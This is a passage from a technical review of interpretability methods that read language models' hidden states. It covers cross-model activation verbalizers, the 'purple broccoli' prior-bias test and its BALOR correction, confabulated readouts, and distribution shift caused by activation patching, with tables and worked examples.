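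Adapter-only transfer seems to beat full training here, 0.260 to 0.254, but the fully trained version used an older recipe with a LoRA rank of 16 instead of 64. In the other direction, with Llama as the donor, transfer from Qwen scored 0.257, compared with 0.274 for full training. If that transfer reused the rank-16 corrections, both differences could mean that rank 64 works better. The transferred versions still score close to the fully trained ones, so the receiving model's question-answering skill carries over to a new donor.

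### Why overlap scores mislead about gist

By ROUGE-L, gist looks slightly easier to recover than facts. For a reference answer $y$ and a generated answer $x$, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}(x,y)}{|x|+|y|},$$

where LCS is the number of words in the longest sequence that both answers contain in the same order, with gaps allowed. One question asked which part of Osaka a place is in. The reference was "Nishinari-ku" and the system answered "the Kita-ku district", which is wrong, but the shared "ku" counts as a word and gives a score of 0.333. Another question asked what type of church the Diocese of Nagoya is. The system's answer, "Catholic church", scored only 0.4, because the reference was eight words long.

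Longer answers can share even more words and still be wrong. For a text about growing demand for solid-state drives, the system described growing demand for measurement instruments and scored 0.773.

The paper therefore also used two language models, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen2.5-14B, to compare answers with the source text. They rated 50 answers per task from 0 to 5. The table shows the share of answers rated at least 3, meaning at least partly supported. Each range gives the two judges' results.

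| Task | Topic | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | 64–70% | 24–30% |
| Classification | 40–54% | 24–26% |
| Gist | 8–16% | 4–6% |

Gist is now by far the weakest task. Part of the gap in topic ratings may come from the questions, since "What country is this place located in?" shows that the text is about a place, while a request for the main idea gives no hint of the topic. Gist is therefore the closest of the three tasks to an open-ended readout, and the system rarely got even the topic right on it.

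The paper also reports better results on concrete subjects than on abstract ones. BERTScore was 0.475 for Wikipedia passages about people and 0.450 for places, but 0.313 for concepts and 0.274 to 0.319 for sentiment and emotion. However, the labels are unreliable, as the published examples include an election filed under people, a video streamer under events and a plant species under concepts. The reference answers also range from single names to whole sentences, which affects the scores. The judges' ratings are better evidence that abstract content is hard to recover.

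### Which part supplies the content

The paper removes parts of the system to separate the adapter's contribution from the receiving model's. Without the adapter's output but with the LoRA corrections, the receiving model still improved considerably on classification. It can learn the usual form of an answer and make a reasonable guess from the question. It stayed much weaker on facts and gist, which need information about the particular text. With the first-stage adapter and no LoRA corrections, it did slightly better than the original model. A randomly initialised adapter didn't help.

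The verbalizer's answers also depend on the questions used in training. A version trained only on classification and gist had a BERTScore of 0.143 on facts, compared with 0.361 for a version trained on all three tasks. Both versions started from the same first-stage adapter, so a fact missing from an answer may still be present in the hidden state. Training on facts afterwards, instead of together with the other tasks, reduced the score on classification and gist from 0.314 to 0.195.

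The source layer made less difference. Each of the six layers tested, between layers 3 and 33 of Qwen3-4B, had its own trained adapter. Scores generally rose towards the middle and were best in the middle-to-late layers. Layer 27 had the highest word overlap, by a small margin. Because the adapters differed, the scores depend on both how much information a layer holds and how well its adapter can extract it.

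Models almost always read facts from their own states better than Qwen3-4B did. The results were mixed on classification and gist. According to the paper, this suggests that high-level meaning survives the move between models better than precise facts do. But when hardly any gist answers are right, similar scores might only mean that both readers fail equally often.

### Whether success shows a shared representation

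An adapter with 241 million parameters may do much of the decoding itself. It could recover the source text from the donor's state and pass it on in a form close to the receiving model's word embeddings, which the first training stage rewards. If so, the two models would need to share only the text, and their hidden states could be organised quite differently. The ablation experiments show that the answers depend on the donor's state, but they don't show where the decoding happens.

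The test questions can't settle this, because Qwen3-14B wrote the answers from the text alone. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) measures how well text recovery works on similar tests. The researchers trained a model to reconstruct the input text from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's hidden states, then gave the reconstruction to an ordinary copy of Llama without access to those states. That copy averaged 64% over six kinds of factual question, the same as a LatentQA reader with direct access to the states.

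They also trained a LatentQA reader from another family, Ministral-8B, on Llama's states. It scored between 0% and 20% on the six kinds of question, compared with 30% to 83% for a Llama reader given states from the same layer. The Ministral reader had no separate adapter or text-reconstruction stage, and the questions were unlike its training data. UAV answers questions about new texts, but the texts and questions are of the same kinds as in training. Either difference could explain why UAV does much better than the Ministral reader.

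A linear map leaves less room for decoding inside the adapter. *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language*, a small informal test, used penalised least squares to map states from Qwen2.5-7B to Gemma-3-27B. A reader already trained on Gemma's states then described 45 SAE features from Qwen. These descriptions matched those from Qwen's own reader much more closely than descriptions of random directions did. This is more direct evidence of shared structure than UAV's results, though other Qwen features would have been a stricter control than random directions.

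### Models that explain their own features better

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) found a much larger advantage for models reading themselves. They fine-tuned five models to describe SAE features of Llama-3.1-8B. Each model receives a feature as a single vector before its first layer and learns to write the feature's label. For Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-70B, they added one linear projection for each source layer and trained it along with the model.

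They tested the models on 1,550 new features and on two kinds of vector absent from training, ordinary hidden states and differences between pairs of hidden states. For features, the score in the table is a language model's rating, out of 100, of how well the description matches the existing label. For the other two, a separate model uses the description to predict where in a text the vector's direction will be active, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and actual patterns, times 100.

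| Model writing the description | New features | Hidden states | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (itself) | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random initial projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained, best of five scales | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |

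Llama-3-8B does as well as Llama-3.1-8B itself. The two models' hidden states are almost the same, with a similarity of 97% at matching positions. The similarity is 85% for the Instruct version, 21% for the 70B model with its pre-trained projection and about zero for Qwen. Scores on hidden states follow the same order as these similarities. The advantage therefore seems to come from a shared coordinate system and doesn't require a model to read itself. The Activation Oracles that Karvonen and colleagues trained on an original model and used on its fine-tuned versions fit this explanation.

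Similarity isn't the only influence, though. When Li, Guo and colleagues used Gemma-2-9B as the donor, its instruction-tuned version scored 57.1 on new features, higher than Gemma-2-9B itself at 43.5. Llama-3.1-8B scored 34.5.

### Tasks, training and adapter size

The reader's task differs between the two studies. UAV's questions are about the source text, whose meaning doesn't depend on which model processes it. An SAE feature is part of one model's internal organisation, so another model is less likely to have a matching direction.

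Li, Guo and colleagues also tested whether models can predict how a change to the donor's input or hidden states would alter its output. Models again did best when predicting themselves. Qwen3-8B gave exactly the right prediction for 64.0% of changes to its own hidden states, compared with 54.1% for Llama-3.1-8B. But Qwen still reached 59.9% without the inserted vector, so most of its advantage on that task comes from being good at predicting its own behaviour rather than from reading the vector.

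The training data account for another part of the difference. With only 1,024 features per layer, or 0.8% of the full set, Llama reached 71% of its final score on new features (about 54 points) and Qwen reached 35% (about 25 points). Training on all the data narrowed this gap from 29 points to 6. On hidden states, however, adding features narrowed the gap only from about 34 points to 29. Qwen had learned to read the kind of vector it trained on, but not another kind from the same donor. UAV wasn't tested for this, because it was both trained and tested on ordinary hidden states.

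Adapter size could matter too. UAV's adapter has 241 million parameters for a single donor layer and spreads its output over 64 positions, whereas Qwen3-8B had one matrix per layer and a single position. But starting the 70B model's projection from a least-squares fit between the two models' hidden states improved its result on hidden states from 12.6 to 33.8 without adding parameters. So a good initial alignment can partly substitute for a larger adapter.

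The differences in task and test data probably explain much of the disagreement, but no experiment has varied them separately from adapter size. One could train UAV's receiving model on the same questions with a purely linear adapter. If that worked nearly as well, the objection that the adapter does the decoding would be much weaker. One could also give Li, Guo and colleagues' Qwen model the large adapter. If it still failed on unfamiliar kinds of vector, the adapter's size would not make up for the lack of similarity between the models.

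## The purple broccoli test: content that depends on context

In the sentence "Here is a purple broccoli", the colour comes only from the context, and what a language model learned about broccoli in training suggests green. Gong, Yang and colleagues (2026) used sentences like this in *Faithful-Patchscopes* to test whether a readout reflects the hidden state or the receiving model's prior associations. When they patched the hidden state at "broccoli" over "x" in the question "The color of x is green or purple?", the model often answered "green".

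### How the test works

The colour test uses 1,146 everyday nouns. For each noun, the researchers found the two colours that appear with it most often in RedPajama, an open imitation of Llama's training text. The source sentence gives the noun the second most common colour. The researchers then ask which colour it is, offering both options, once in each order. The show rate is the share of answers that match the source sentence. Smaller sets cover gender, age and culture. For example, one source sentence is "Here is a Jewish Ajahn" (a title for Thai Buddhist teachers), and the options are Buddhism and Judaism.

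A noun counts as biased for a model if, without context, the model picks the more common colour in both orders. The number of biased nouns ranged from 166 for Llama 2 7B to 516 for Qwen3 4B, with Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3 8B in between.

The test patches hidden states from each model into the same model at the same layer: layer 13 in Llama 2, 11 in Llama 3.2, 21 in Llama 3 and 24 in Qwen3. Because the source and target layers are the same, a mismatch in norm, mean or orientation can't explain the errors.

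The show rate was lower for biased nouns than for the others in all four models, by 11.84% to 28.47%, with an average of 18.84%. For biased nouns, it ranged from 23.40% to 48.20%, below the 50% expected from guessing between the two colours. The layers and the question were the same for both groups, which suggests that the gap comes from the model's prior, its preference before it sees any evidence. But the nouns also differ, and a model might encode an odd colour less strongly than an ordinary one.

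### Whether the state contains "purple"

Gong and colleagues used two measurements to find a layer where the state contains the colour and the model can still use it. They applied the logit lens at each layer and subtracted the score for green from the score for purple. They also trained a linear probe to find a direction for each colour, and measured how closely each direction matched the change in the patched state that would most increase the correct answer's probability. They chose the layer using a weighted average of the two measurements, with 80% of the weight on the logit lens.

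These measurements make it plausible that the states contain the colour, but they don't prove it for the patched state. Before applying the logit lens, the researchers added "What color is broccoli?" to the source sentence. In these models a token can't receive information from later text, so the added question can't change the state at the first "broccoli". If they applied the lens to a later token, they measured a different state from the one in the patching test. They also rescaled the lens scores to run from 0 to 1, so even at the best layer, purple may not score higher than green. Testing a probe on new nouns, using the exact states they patched, would give more direct evidence.

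### Correcting for the prior

Their correction, BALOR, compares the model's output scores with and without the patch. The target prompt $T$ contains the patched state. The contrast prompt $T^*$ contains the ordinary word instead, as in "The color of broccoli is green or purple?", so its scores $l(y \mid T^*)$ reflect only the prior. The corrected probabilities are

$$p(y \mid T) = \text{softmax}\big[(1+\alpha)\,l(y \mid T) - \alpha\,l(y \mid T^*)\big],$$

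where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction.

Here is an invented example with $\alpha = 1$.

| Answer | Unpatched score | Patched score | Change | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 4.0 | 3.5 | −0.5 | 2 × 3.5 − 4.0 = 3.0 |
| Purple | 1.0 | 2.5 | +1.5 | 2 × 2.5 − 1.0 = 4.0 |

The patch raises purple and lowers green, but green started far enough ahead to keep a one-point lead. After the correction, purple leads by one point. In general, purple's lead is $-1 + 2\alpha$, so the answer changes to purple when $\alpha$ is above 0.5.

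The table below shows the percentage of answers that match the source sentence, before and after the correction. In the open-ended version, the prompt gives examples of nouns with colours, and the model completes the last one instead of choosing between two options.

| Model | Colour, two options | Colour, open-ended | Culture, two options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 37.1 → 49.4 | 5.4 → 52.1 | 36.8 → 54.4 |
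| Llama 3.2 1B | 39.1 → 71.7 | 14.2 → 69.8 | 35.9 → 57.6 |
| Llama 3 8B | 23.4 → 56.4 | 11.0 → 47.6 | 9.7 → 39.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 48.2 → 73.5 | 18.4 → 68.9 | 45.7 → 74.1 |

The paper describes the best gain as a relative improvement of 33%, but the increase from 23.4 to 56.4 is 33 percentage points. The 18.84% fall is probably in percentage points too. The correction usually beat instructions such as "Use only internal evidence from the input", but on open-ended gender questions that instruction brought Llama 2 to 82%, compared with 38% for BALOR.

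The two-option results are weaker evidence than they look, because the correct answer is always the one the model wouldn't normally choose. Suppose a damaged state contains no colour and only makes the placeholder less like broccoli. The score for green falls from 4.0 to 2.0, and the score for purple stays at 1.0. With $\alpha = 1$, the corrected scores are 0 for green and 1 for purple, so the method gives the correct answer without any evidence of purple. The open-ended results are more convincing, since weakening green doesn't by itself favour purple over every other colour. But the examples in the prompt all pair nouns with their less common colours, which may encourage unusual answers. All the BALOR tests use nouns with the unexpected attribute, so they can't show how often the method would answer "purple" for a green broccoli.

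BALOR also can't recover anything that doesn't affect the scores. If the patch doesn't change the gap between green and purple, the correction doesn't change it either, for any $\alpha$. And BALOR requires knowing which word the state came from, which is easy for "broccoli" but harder for a state that summarises a paragraph.

### Three causes of a wrong readout

A wrong "green" has much the same possible causes as a wrong answer from an Activation Oracle, except that one of them is the model's prior rather than habits learned in training. An experiment can separate these causes by testing the same state in several ways.

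| Cause | Control | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The state lacks the colour | A linear probe on the patched states, tested on new nouns | The probe can't tell purple from green |
| The receiving layer can't use it | An adapter trained on other content, or another target layer | The probe succeeds, and the readout becomes correct with the adapter |
| The prior outweighs it | The same question with the ordinary word and no patch | The patch raises purple relative to green, but green still wins |

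None of these results is conclusive alone. A probe may fail because the colour isn't encoded linearly. An adapter trained on purple vegetables could learn to favour purple, so its training data must exclude the colours under test. The causes can also occur together, since a poor fit may weaken the evidence for purple enough for an ordinary prior to outweigh it.

Each control also needs a comparison with a patch from an unrelated text. One could patch in the state for "broccoli" from "Here is a broccoli" and from "Here is a green broccoli", as well as the state for another purple object. If a method outputs "purple" as often for the first two as for the purple broccoli, its output doesn't depend on the colour in the sentence. The state for the other object would show whether a readout of "purple" is related to broccoli.

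*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) shows why such comparisons matter. It examined fine-tuned models that each had a different target word, and counted how often a description mentioned another model's word. Most words rarely appeared by mistake, but for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions of models with other target words. The high success rate for "book" was therefore partly due to the describing model's general tendency to produce the word.

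In the forced-choice test by Torrielli and colleagues, the oracles often wrote a generic word even when the scores contained enough information to identify the secret word. This suggests that a trained reader's prior can hide content too.

### Comparing readouts with the input text

A correct readout can also come from the prior, in which case it isn't evidence that the donor encodes the information. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, by Li and colleagues, tests for this. They call information privileged if it's available from the donor's internal states but not from its input text.

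The six kinds of factual question in their text-recovery test came from earlier evaluations of readouts. As a simpler baseline, they gave the receiving model the source text itself, without any hidden states. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct again matched the LatentQA reader's 64%, while Patchscopes reached 38%. In Ministral-8B, the text alone gave 68%, LatentQA 61% and Patchscopes 27%. This doesn't prove that the readers ignored the donor's knowledge, but these questions can't show that they used it. (Patchscopes was also unstable. Running the same jobs in a different order changed its Llama average from 38% to 49%.)

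Next, they fine-tuned donors on facts about invented people. In the first dataset, the facts fit the names, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. In the second, the researchers shuffled the facts, so he comes from France and likes skiing. In the third, the names and facts are both made up, including a sport called Zephyrball. They then gave untrained and LatentQA readers only the donor's hidden states and asked them about the people. The table shows accuracy averaged over six attributes, including country, food and sport.

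| Donor's training | Receiving model's training | Text alone | Patchscopes | LatentQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts that fit the names | None on these people | 15% | 23% | 33% |
| Shuffled facts | None on these people | 1% | 12% | 4% |
| Made-up names and facts | None on these people | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Made-up names and facts | Made-up names and facts | not tested | 35% | 24% |
| None on these people | Made-up names and facts | not tested | 37% | 27% |

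The shuffled dataset is the closest to purple broccoli. Although the donor had learned the shuffled facts, the readers matched the original ones better. The name alone made Pakistan likely. Most of the 12% for Patchscopes came from sports and board games, where there are few common answers and each question gets 32 attempts.

The last row is the clearest evidence of invention. The donor had no information about the made-up people, yet the receiving model answered about as well as when the donor did. The receiving model's own training was enough to produce the answers once the state had conveyed the name.

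The zeros for made-up facts are less informative. To answer "Zephyrball", a model has to spell out a word it has never seen, which would be difficult even if it read the state perfectly. The states also may not have contained the facts in an accessible form. On a larger version of this dataset, with at most ten possible answers per attribute, a linear probe averaged only 25%. Activation Oracles later recovered some shuffled facts, so trained readers can convey some privileged information.

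### Reducing invented content

These errors are hard to trace when a reader answers a question directly from a hidden state, because the question itself suggests a certain kind of answer. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) splits the task between two models. The first, the inverter, tries to reconstruct the source text without seeing any question. The second then answers using only this reconstruction, which a person can inspect.

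The inverter uses the same kind of adapter as the Universal Activation Verbalizer (UAV). After ordinary training on reconstruction, it goes through several rounds of preference training:

1. The inverter writes eight reconstructions of each training text.
2. Another model answers a question about the gist and one about a detail from each reconstruction, and a judge compares the answers with the source text.
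3. A third score measures how well the names and numbers match.
4. Training makes the best reconstruction more likely and the worst less likely.

On states from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, this training raised the average score on gist and detail questions from 0.458 to 0.608 (out of 1). UAV scored 0.492, and an untrained Patchscopes prompt scored 0.027. In a smaller experiment, training only on the best reconstructions, without contrasting them with the worst, gave almost no improvement. But Qwen3-32B scored the outputs in both training and this test, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce outputs that Qwen3-32B scores highly.

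Two tests on unfamiliar kinds of text used other scoring methods. The source texts were 250 one-sentence summaries about fictitious patients in one test and 250 harmful requests in the other. The first four score columns give percentages, and the last two give a judge's average rating out of 100.

| Method | Correct name | Invented name | Correct age, within 2 years | Correct sex | Medical finding | Intent of request |
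|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAV | 8 | 87 | 32 | 100 | 4 | 66 |
| Activation Oracle | 1 | 99 | 33 | 99 | 1 | 54 |
| LatentQA | 9 | 90 | 39 | 100 | 2 | 57 |
| Inverter, before preference training | 0 | 6 | 49 | 96 | 11 | 64 |
| Inverter, after four rounds | 3 | 10 | 27 | 70 | 12 | 77 |
| No source text | 0 | 0 | 20 | 70 | 0 | 7 |
| Original source text | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 99 |

Separating the two steps causes the large fall in invented names, because the fall is already present before preference training. The other readers had learned to answer every question, so they produced a name when asked for one. The inverter usually wrote "a 45 year old woman" and left the name out.

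The inverter still invented other details. For a 17-year-old with chest pain, the reconstruction before preference training described a sore throat, a fever and a swollen lymph node. A low rate of invented names therefore does not imply a low rate of invention overall. Preference training improved the readout of intent but reduced accuracy on the patient's sex to the level reached with no source text. It also raised the share of main test set outputs with heavy repetition from 0.6% to 28.4%.

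Another approach judges a description by how well a second model can rebuild the hidden state from it. A natural language autoencoder trains the describing model and the rebuilding model together. This rewards text that identifies the state, whether or not it is true. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which descriptions identified the right state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, although linear probes were better at classifying the same states. Chen's *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026) reports that, during training, descriptions became more useful for predicting the donor's behaviour but also gained unsupported details. Chen's alternative, Flow-NLA, trains the second model to predict the range of states that fit a description instead of one best guess. It kept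 the gain in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details in Qwen, Gemma and Apertus models.

A reader could also avoid false claims by being vague, so *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) tests separately for invented details and for statements too generic to be wrong.

### Why familiar names are easier

The prior usually helps when the state comes from a familiar name such as Diana, Princess of Wales, because the vector only has to identify her. Even if a poor fit removes half the information in the vector, the rest may be enough to identify her.

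When the context sets an attribute, identifying the word favours the wrong answer. In the invented broccoli example, green leads by 3 points without the patch, and the patch shifts the balance by 2 points towards purple, so green still wins. A state that identified broccoli more clearly but carried no more information about colour would strengthen the case for green. The evidence for purple has to exceed 3 points, and anything that weakens it makes the error more likely. Shrinkage in a least-squares adapter can weaken it if the adapter predicts unusual colours poorly.

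Abstract content that is specific to one text has a similar problem. A model that identifies a passage as a medical note can easily continue with a typical illness, and each wrong word makes a related wrong word more likely. A correction like BALOR is also harder to apply, because there is no single ordinary word to put in a contrast prompt.

But broad themes often survive. For example, the inverter recovered the intent of harmful requests much better than patients' names. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), summarising the original work on natural language autoencoders, reports that claims about a text's theme are supported more often than specific claims, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens are more reliable than those that appear once. A readout of the story about Paris the elderly dog might therefore correctly mention a domestic scene but still place it in France.

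## Testing whether a patched state is abnormal and whether that matters

The purple broccoli test avoided a mismatch in norm, mean or orientation by patching each state into the layer it came from. When the source and target layers or models differ, researchers have to measure how abnormal the patched state is and then test whether this affects the readout. Most of the evidence on both points comes from simpler experiments that change part of a hidden state and leave it in the same layer.

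Even these changes often move a state off the model's natural distribution, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. Suppose a layer's natural states have two coordinates and fill a disc of radius $r$. Measured from the centre, $(r, 0)$ and $(0, r)$ are both natural states. A patch that takes the first coordinate from one and the second from the other gives $(r, r)$, which lies at a distance of

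$$\sqrt{r^2 + r^2} = r\sqrt2$$

from the centre, about 41% too far out. Each coordinate has a normal value, but the combination never occurs. Grant and colleagues prove that the only convex shapes without this problem are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

They then measured three common methods in language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the difference between two groups' average states.
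- SAE reconstruction replaces a state with the SAE's approximation of it.
- Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which directions carry a particular variable, then swaps only the part of the state along those directions.

Grant and colleagues compared natural and altered states using the earth mover's distance, which is roughly the average distance the points of one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. For all three methods, the altered states were further from natural states than two sets of natural states were from each other. They stress that this doesn't make the methods invalid.

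The disc argument doesn't apply to copying a whole state within a layer, because this doesn't mix states. The copied vector is natural, and only its surroundings change. When a whole state moves to another layer or model, the entire vector comes from a different distribution, so the mismatch could easily be larger than in any of these three methods. This is an inference, because Grant and colleagues didn't test this kind of patching. Their distinction between harmless and harmful abnormality still applies, because it depends only on what the later layers do with a vector.

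### Harmless and pernicious divergence

Grant and colleagues call a state divergent if it lies outside the natural distribution. Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. If a weight matrix $W$ maps a direction $v$ to zero, then

$$W(h + v) = Wh + Wv = Wh,$$

and adding $v$ has no effect on the result. For example, a layer that uses only the sum of two coordinates gives the same answer for $(2, 3)$ and $(52, -47)$, even if the second state never occurs naturally.

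In a transformer, normalisation complicates this because the second state is about 19 times as long as the first, so its sum is about 19 times smaller after normalisation. A direction is therefore harmless only if removing it leaves the output of the whole later computation, including the normalisation, unchanged.

Divergence is pernicious if it activates a pathway that natural states never use. Grant and colleagues give an example with three units:

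$$\begin{aligned}
u_1 &= \max(0,\; 0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\
u_2 &= \max(0,\; h_2 - 0.5),\\
u_3 &= \max(0,\; h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4).
\end{aligned}$$

The network answers "A" if the three outputs add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise. The patch adds the difference between the class averages, $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$, to B states to turn them into A states.

| State | Coordinates | $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Total |
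|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A, first kind | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A, second kind | (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B, first kind | (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B, second kind | (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B after the patch | (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

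Both patches produce the answer "A", with totals that are normal for A. But the first B state reaches its total entirely through $u_3$, which is zero for every natural state. Someone who looked only at the answer would wrongly conclude that the patch had used the network's normal mechanism.

A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. Grant and colleagues add a third answer, "C", to the example, along with a signal from the context that favours it. A signal of 0.8 has no effect on the natural states, but it changes the answer for the first patched state from "A" to "C". In a patched readout, the target prompt is part of the context, so a patch that works in one prompt could fail in another for the same reason.

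A hidden pathway undermines a claim about how the receiving model normally arrives at "purple". It matters less to someone who only wants a correct description of the donor's state, as long as the description changes in the right way when the state changes. Fine-tuning an Activation Oracle may well create pathways that the original model never had. If the receiving model hasn't been fine-tuned this way, there is less reason to expect an unusual pathway to lead to the right word.

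### A penalty that keeps states closer to normal

Grant and colleagues tried to reduce divergence by adding a penalty to the training of DAS. For each patched state $\hat h$, they average natural states that have the same values of the relevant variables as $\hat h$ should have. If $\bar h$ is this average, the penalty is

$$\tfrac12\lVert\hat h - \bar h\rVert^2 - \tfrac12\cos(\hat h, \bar h),$$

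so the patched state should end up close to $\bar h$ and point the same way. The penalty changes only the directions that DAS learns, and the language model stays frozen.

In a 7-billion-parameter model, a small penalty reduced the earth mover's distance without lowering accuracy. In an artificial task with ten classes, Grant and colleagues trained with the penalty alone, and the distance along the two relevant features fell from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions learned this way also transferred better to classes outside the training set. Over 30 training runs, the distance explained 73% of the variance in accuracy on those classes. But the runs used three different training objectives, which could have affected both distance and accuracy, so the smaller distance may not have caused the better transfer.

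Grant and colleagues point out that a smaller distance lowers the risk of hidden pathways but doesn't rule them out. The penalty might also harm readouts. Its distance term is smallest when every patched state equals its group's average, so an adapter trained with it could lose details that distinguish states within a group. Least-squares adapters have a similar problem.

Another way to stay close to the natural distribution is to move a state along a curve fitted to natural states. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) compares this with moving the state in a straight line, which pushed the model's predictions far from the intended distribution, while the curve kept them closer. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) uses the same idea. The method requires natural states with known values of the quantity being changed, which are hard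 to collect for a hidden state whose content is unknown.

### Norm ratio and cosine with the mean

The simplest measure of abnormality is the norm ratio, the patched state's norm divided by the typical norm at the target layer. In the earlier example of a late state patched into an early layer, the ratio is 375/100, or 3.75. When a method adds a vector to a state, one can instead compare the vector's norm with the size of a natural change at that layer.

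In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) gave models ten examples of a task with the answers shuffled, then added a steering vector meant to restore the correct task. The natural change is the difference between the final token's state in the shuffled prompt and its state in the same prompt with correct answers. As a reference, they replaced the final token's state with its state from the correct prompt at every layer from the chosen layer onwards. The effects below are percentages of the reference method's gain for the correct answer.

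| Measurement | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of the steering vector | 210.8 | 20.2 |
| Median norm of the natural change | 2.74 | 0.78 |
| Ratio | 77 | 26 |
| Effect of the steering vector | 54% | 82% |
| Effect after shrinking it to natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |
| Effect of the correct prompt's state, at one layer only | 1.4% | −1.5% |

The highly abnormal change worked, while a natural state had almost no effect, so the norm ratio alone doesn't show whether an intervention will work. The natural state may have failed because later layers still read the shuffled examples from earlier positions, although Shih and colleagues didn't test this.

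The study also tested other vectors of the same length. In Qwen, even a vector for a different task had at least 61% of the reference effect, so the steering vector's success there provides little evidence about its specific content. In Llama, the other vectors had little effect or made the correct answer less likely. The study covers only one task and one layer in each model, chosen because steering worked well there.

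The cosine between a state $h$ and the target layer's mean $\mu$ is

$$\cos(h, \mu) = \frac{h\cdot\mu}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert\mu\rVert}.$$

A cosine near zero between the patched state and the mean suggests that the mean is missing, as in a bare SAE feature. A cosine that is too high suggests that the state has lost specific content. In the earlier least-squares example, shrinkage raised the cosine from 60/100 = 0.6 to 60/77 ≈ 0.78. Massive activations can make this measure useless, because two vectors dominated by the same few coordinates have a cosine near 1 whatever else they contain.

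### Mahalanobis distance

Both of these measures ignore how much natural states vary in each direction. The Mahalanobis distance includes this information:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu)},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the target layer's natural states. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this becomes

$$D(h)^2 = \sum_i \left(\frac{h_i-\mu_i}{\sigma_i}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of coordinate $i$. A shift of 2 counts as $2/10 = 0.2$ in a coordinate with a standard deviation of 10, and as $2/0.5 = 4$ in one with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the coordinates are correlated, the formula also detects unusual combinations, such as one coordinate rising without another that normally rises with it.

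Each of the $d$ terms in the sum averages 1, so $D^2$ averages $d$ and a typical normal state lies about $\sqrt d$ from the mean, which is 64 for 4,096 coordinates. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying reward models (which score other models' answers), flags patched states with a distance above 2 by default. In thousands of dimensions, this threshold would also flag nearly every natural state. The library then labels a flagged patch pernicious if its effect is at least 10% of the original difference in scores. If every patch is flagged, the label only separates patches with a large effect from those with a small one.

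A state can also be seriously abnormal in one direction without its total distance looking unusual. A shift of four standard deviations along a single direction raises the typical distance only from 64 to $\sqrt{4096 + 16} \approx 64.1$. If the states follow a normal distribution, the distance already varies by about 0.7 between natural states. It therefore helps to check small groups of directions separately, including any direction known to carry the content of interest.

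Estimating the covariance matrix takes a lot of data. For 4,096 coordinates, the matrix has about 8.4 million distinct entries, and an estimate from 4,096 or fewer states can't be inverted. *Continual Visual Anomaly Detection on the Edge* (2026), a study of image models, describes a method that adds 0.01 to each diagonal entry so that the matrix can be inverted. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025) also tried measuring distance only along the directions with the most variance.

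Either adjustment changes which distances are typical, and real states aren't exactly Gaussian, so the threshold has to be estimated from data. One can calculate the distance for several thousand natural states that weren't used to estimate $\mu$ and $\Sigma$, then use the 99th percentile of those distances as the threshold. These states should come from the target layer and from similar token positions, since an opening token with massive activations would look abnormal next to ordinary words even without patching.

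### Testing whether distance predicts harm

In an ordinary model, nobody knows which successful patches used a hidden pathway. In their September preprint *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) solved this by planting hidden pathways in GPT-2 small, Pythia 1.4B, Pythia 6.9B and Qwen2.5 7B.

Each pathway contains units that activate only when their input exceeds its highest value on the test prompts. The pathways therefore stay inactive on those prompts and don't change the models' answers. A patch can push the input above this threshold and activate them. The researchers then switch the pathways off and run the patch again. If a patch that gave the intended answer no longer does, it had worked through the wrong mechanism.

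The tests covered about 1.4 million interventions on two tasks. In one, the model chooses between "is" and "are" after a phrase such as "The keys near the cabinet". In the other, it chooses between "he" and "she". The interventions included whole-state patches, mean-difference patches and several kinds of DAS, all within one layer.

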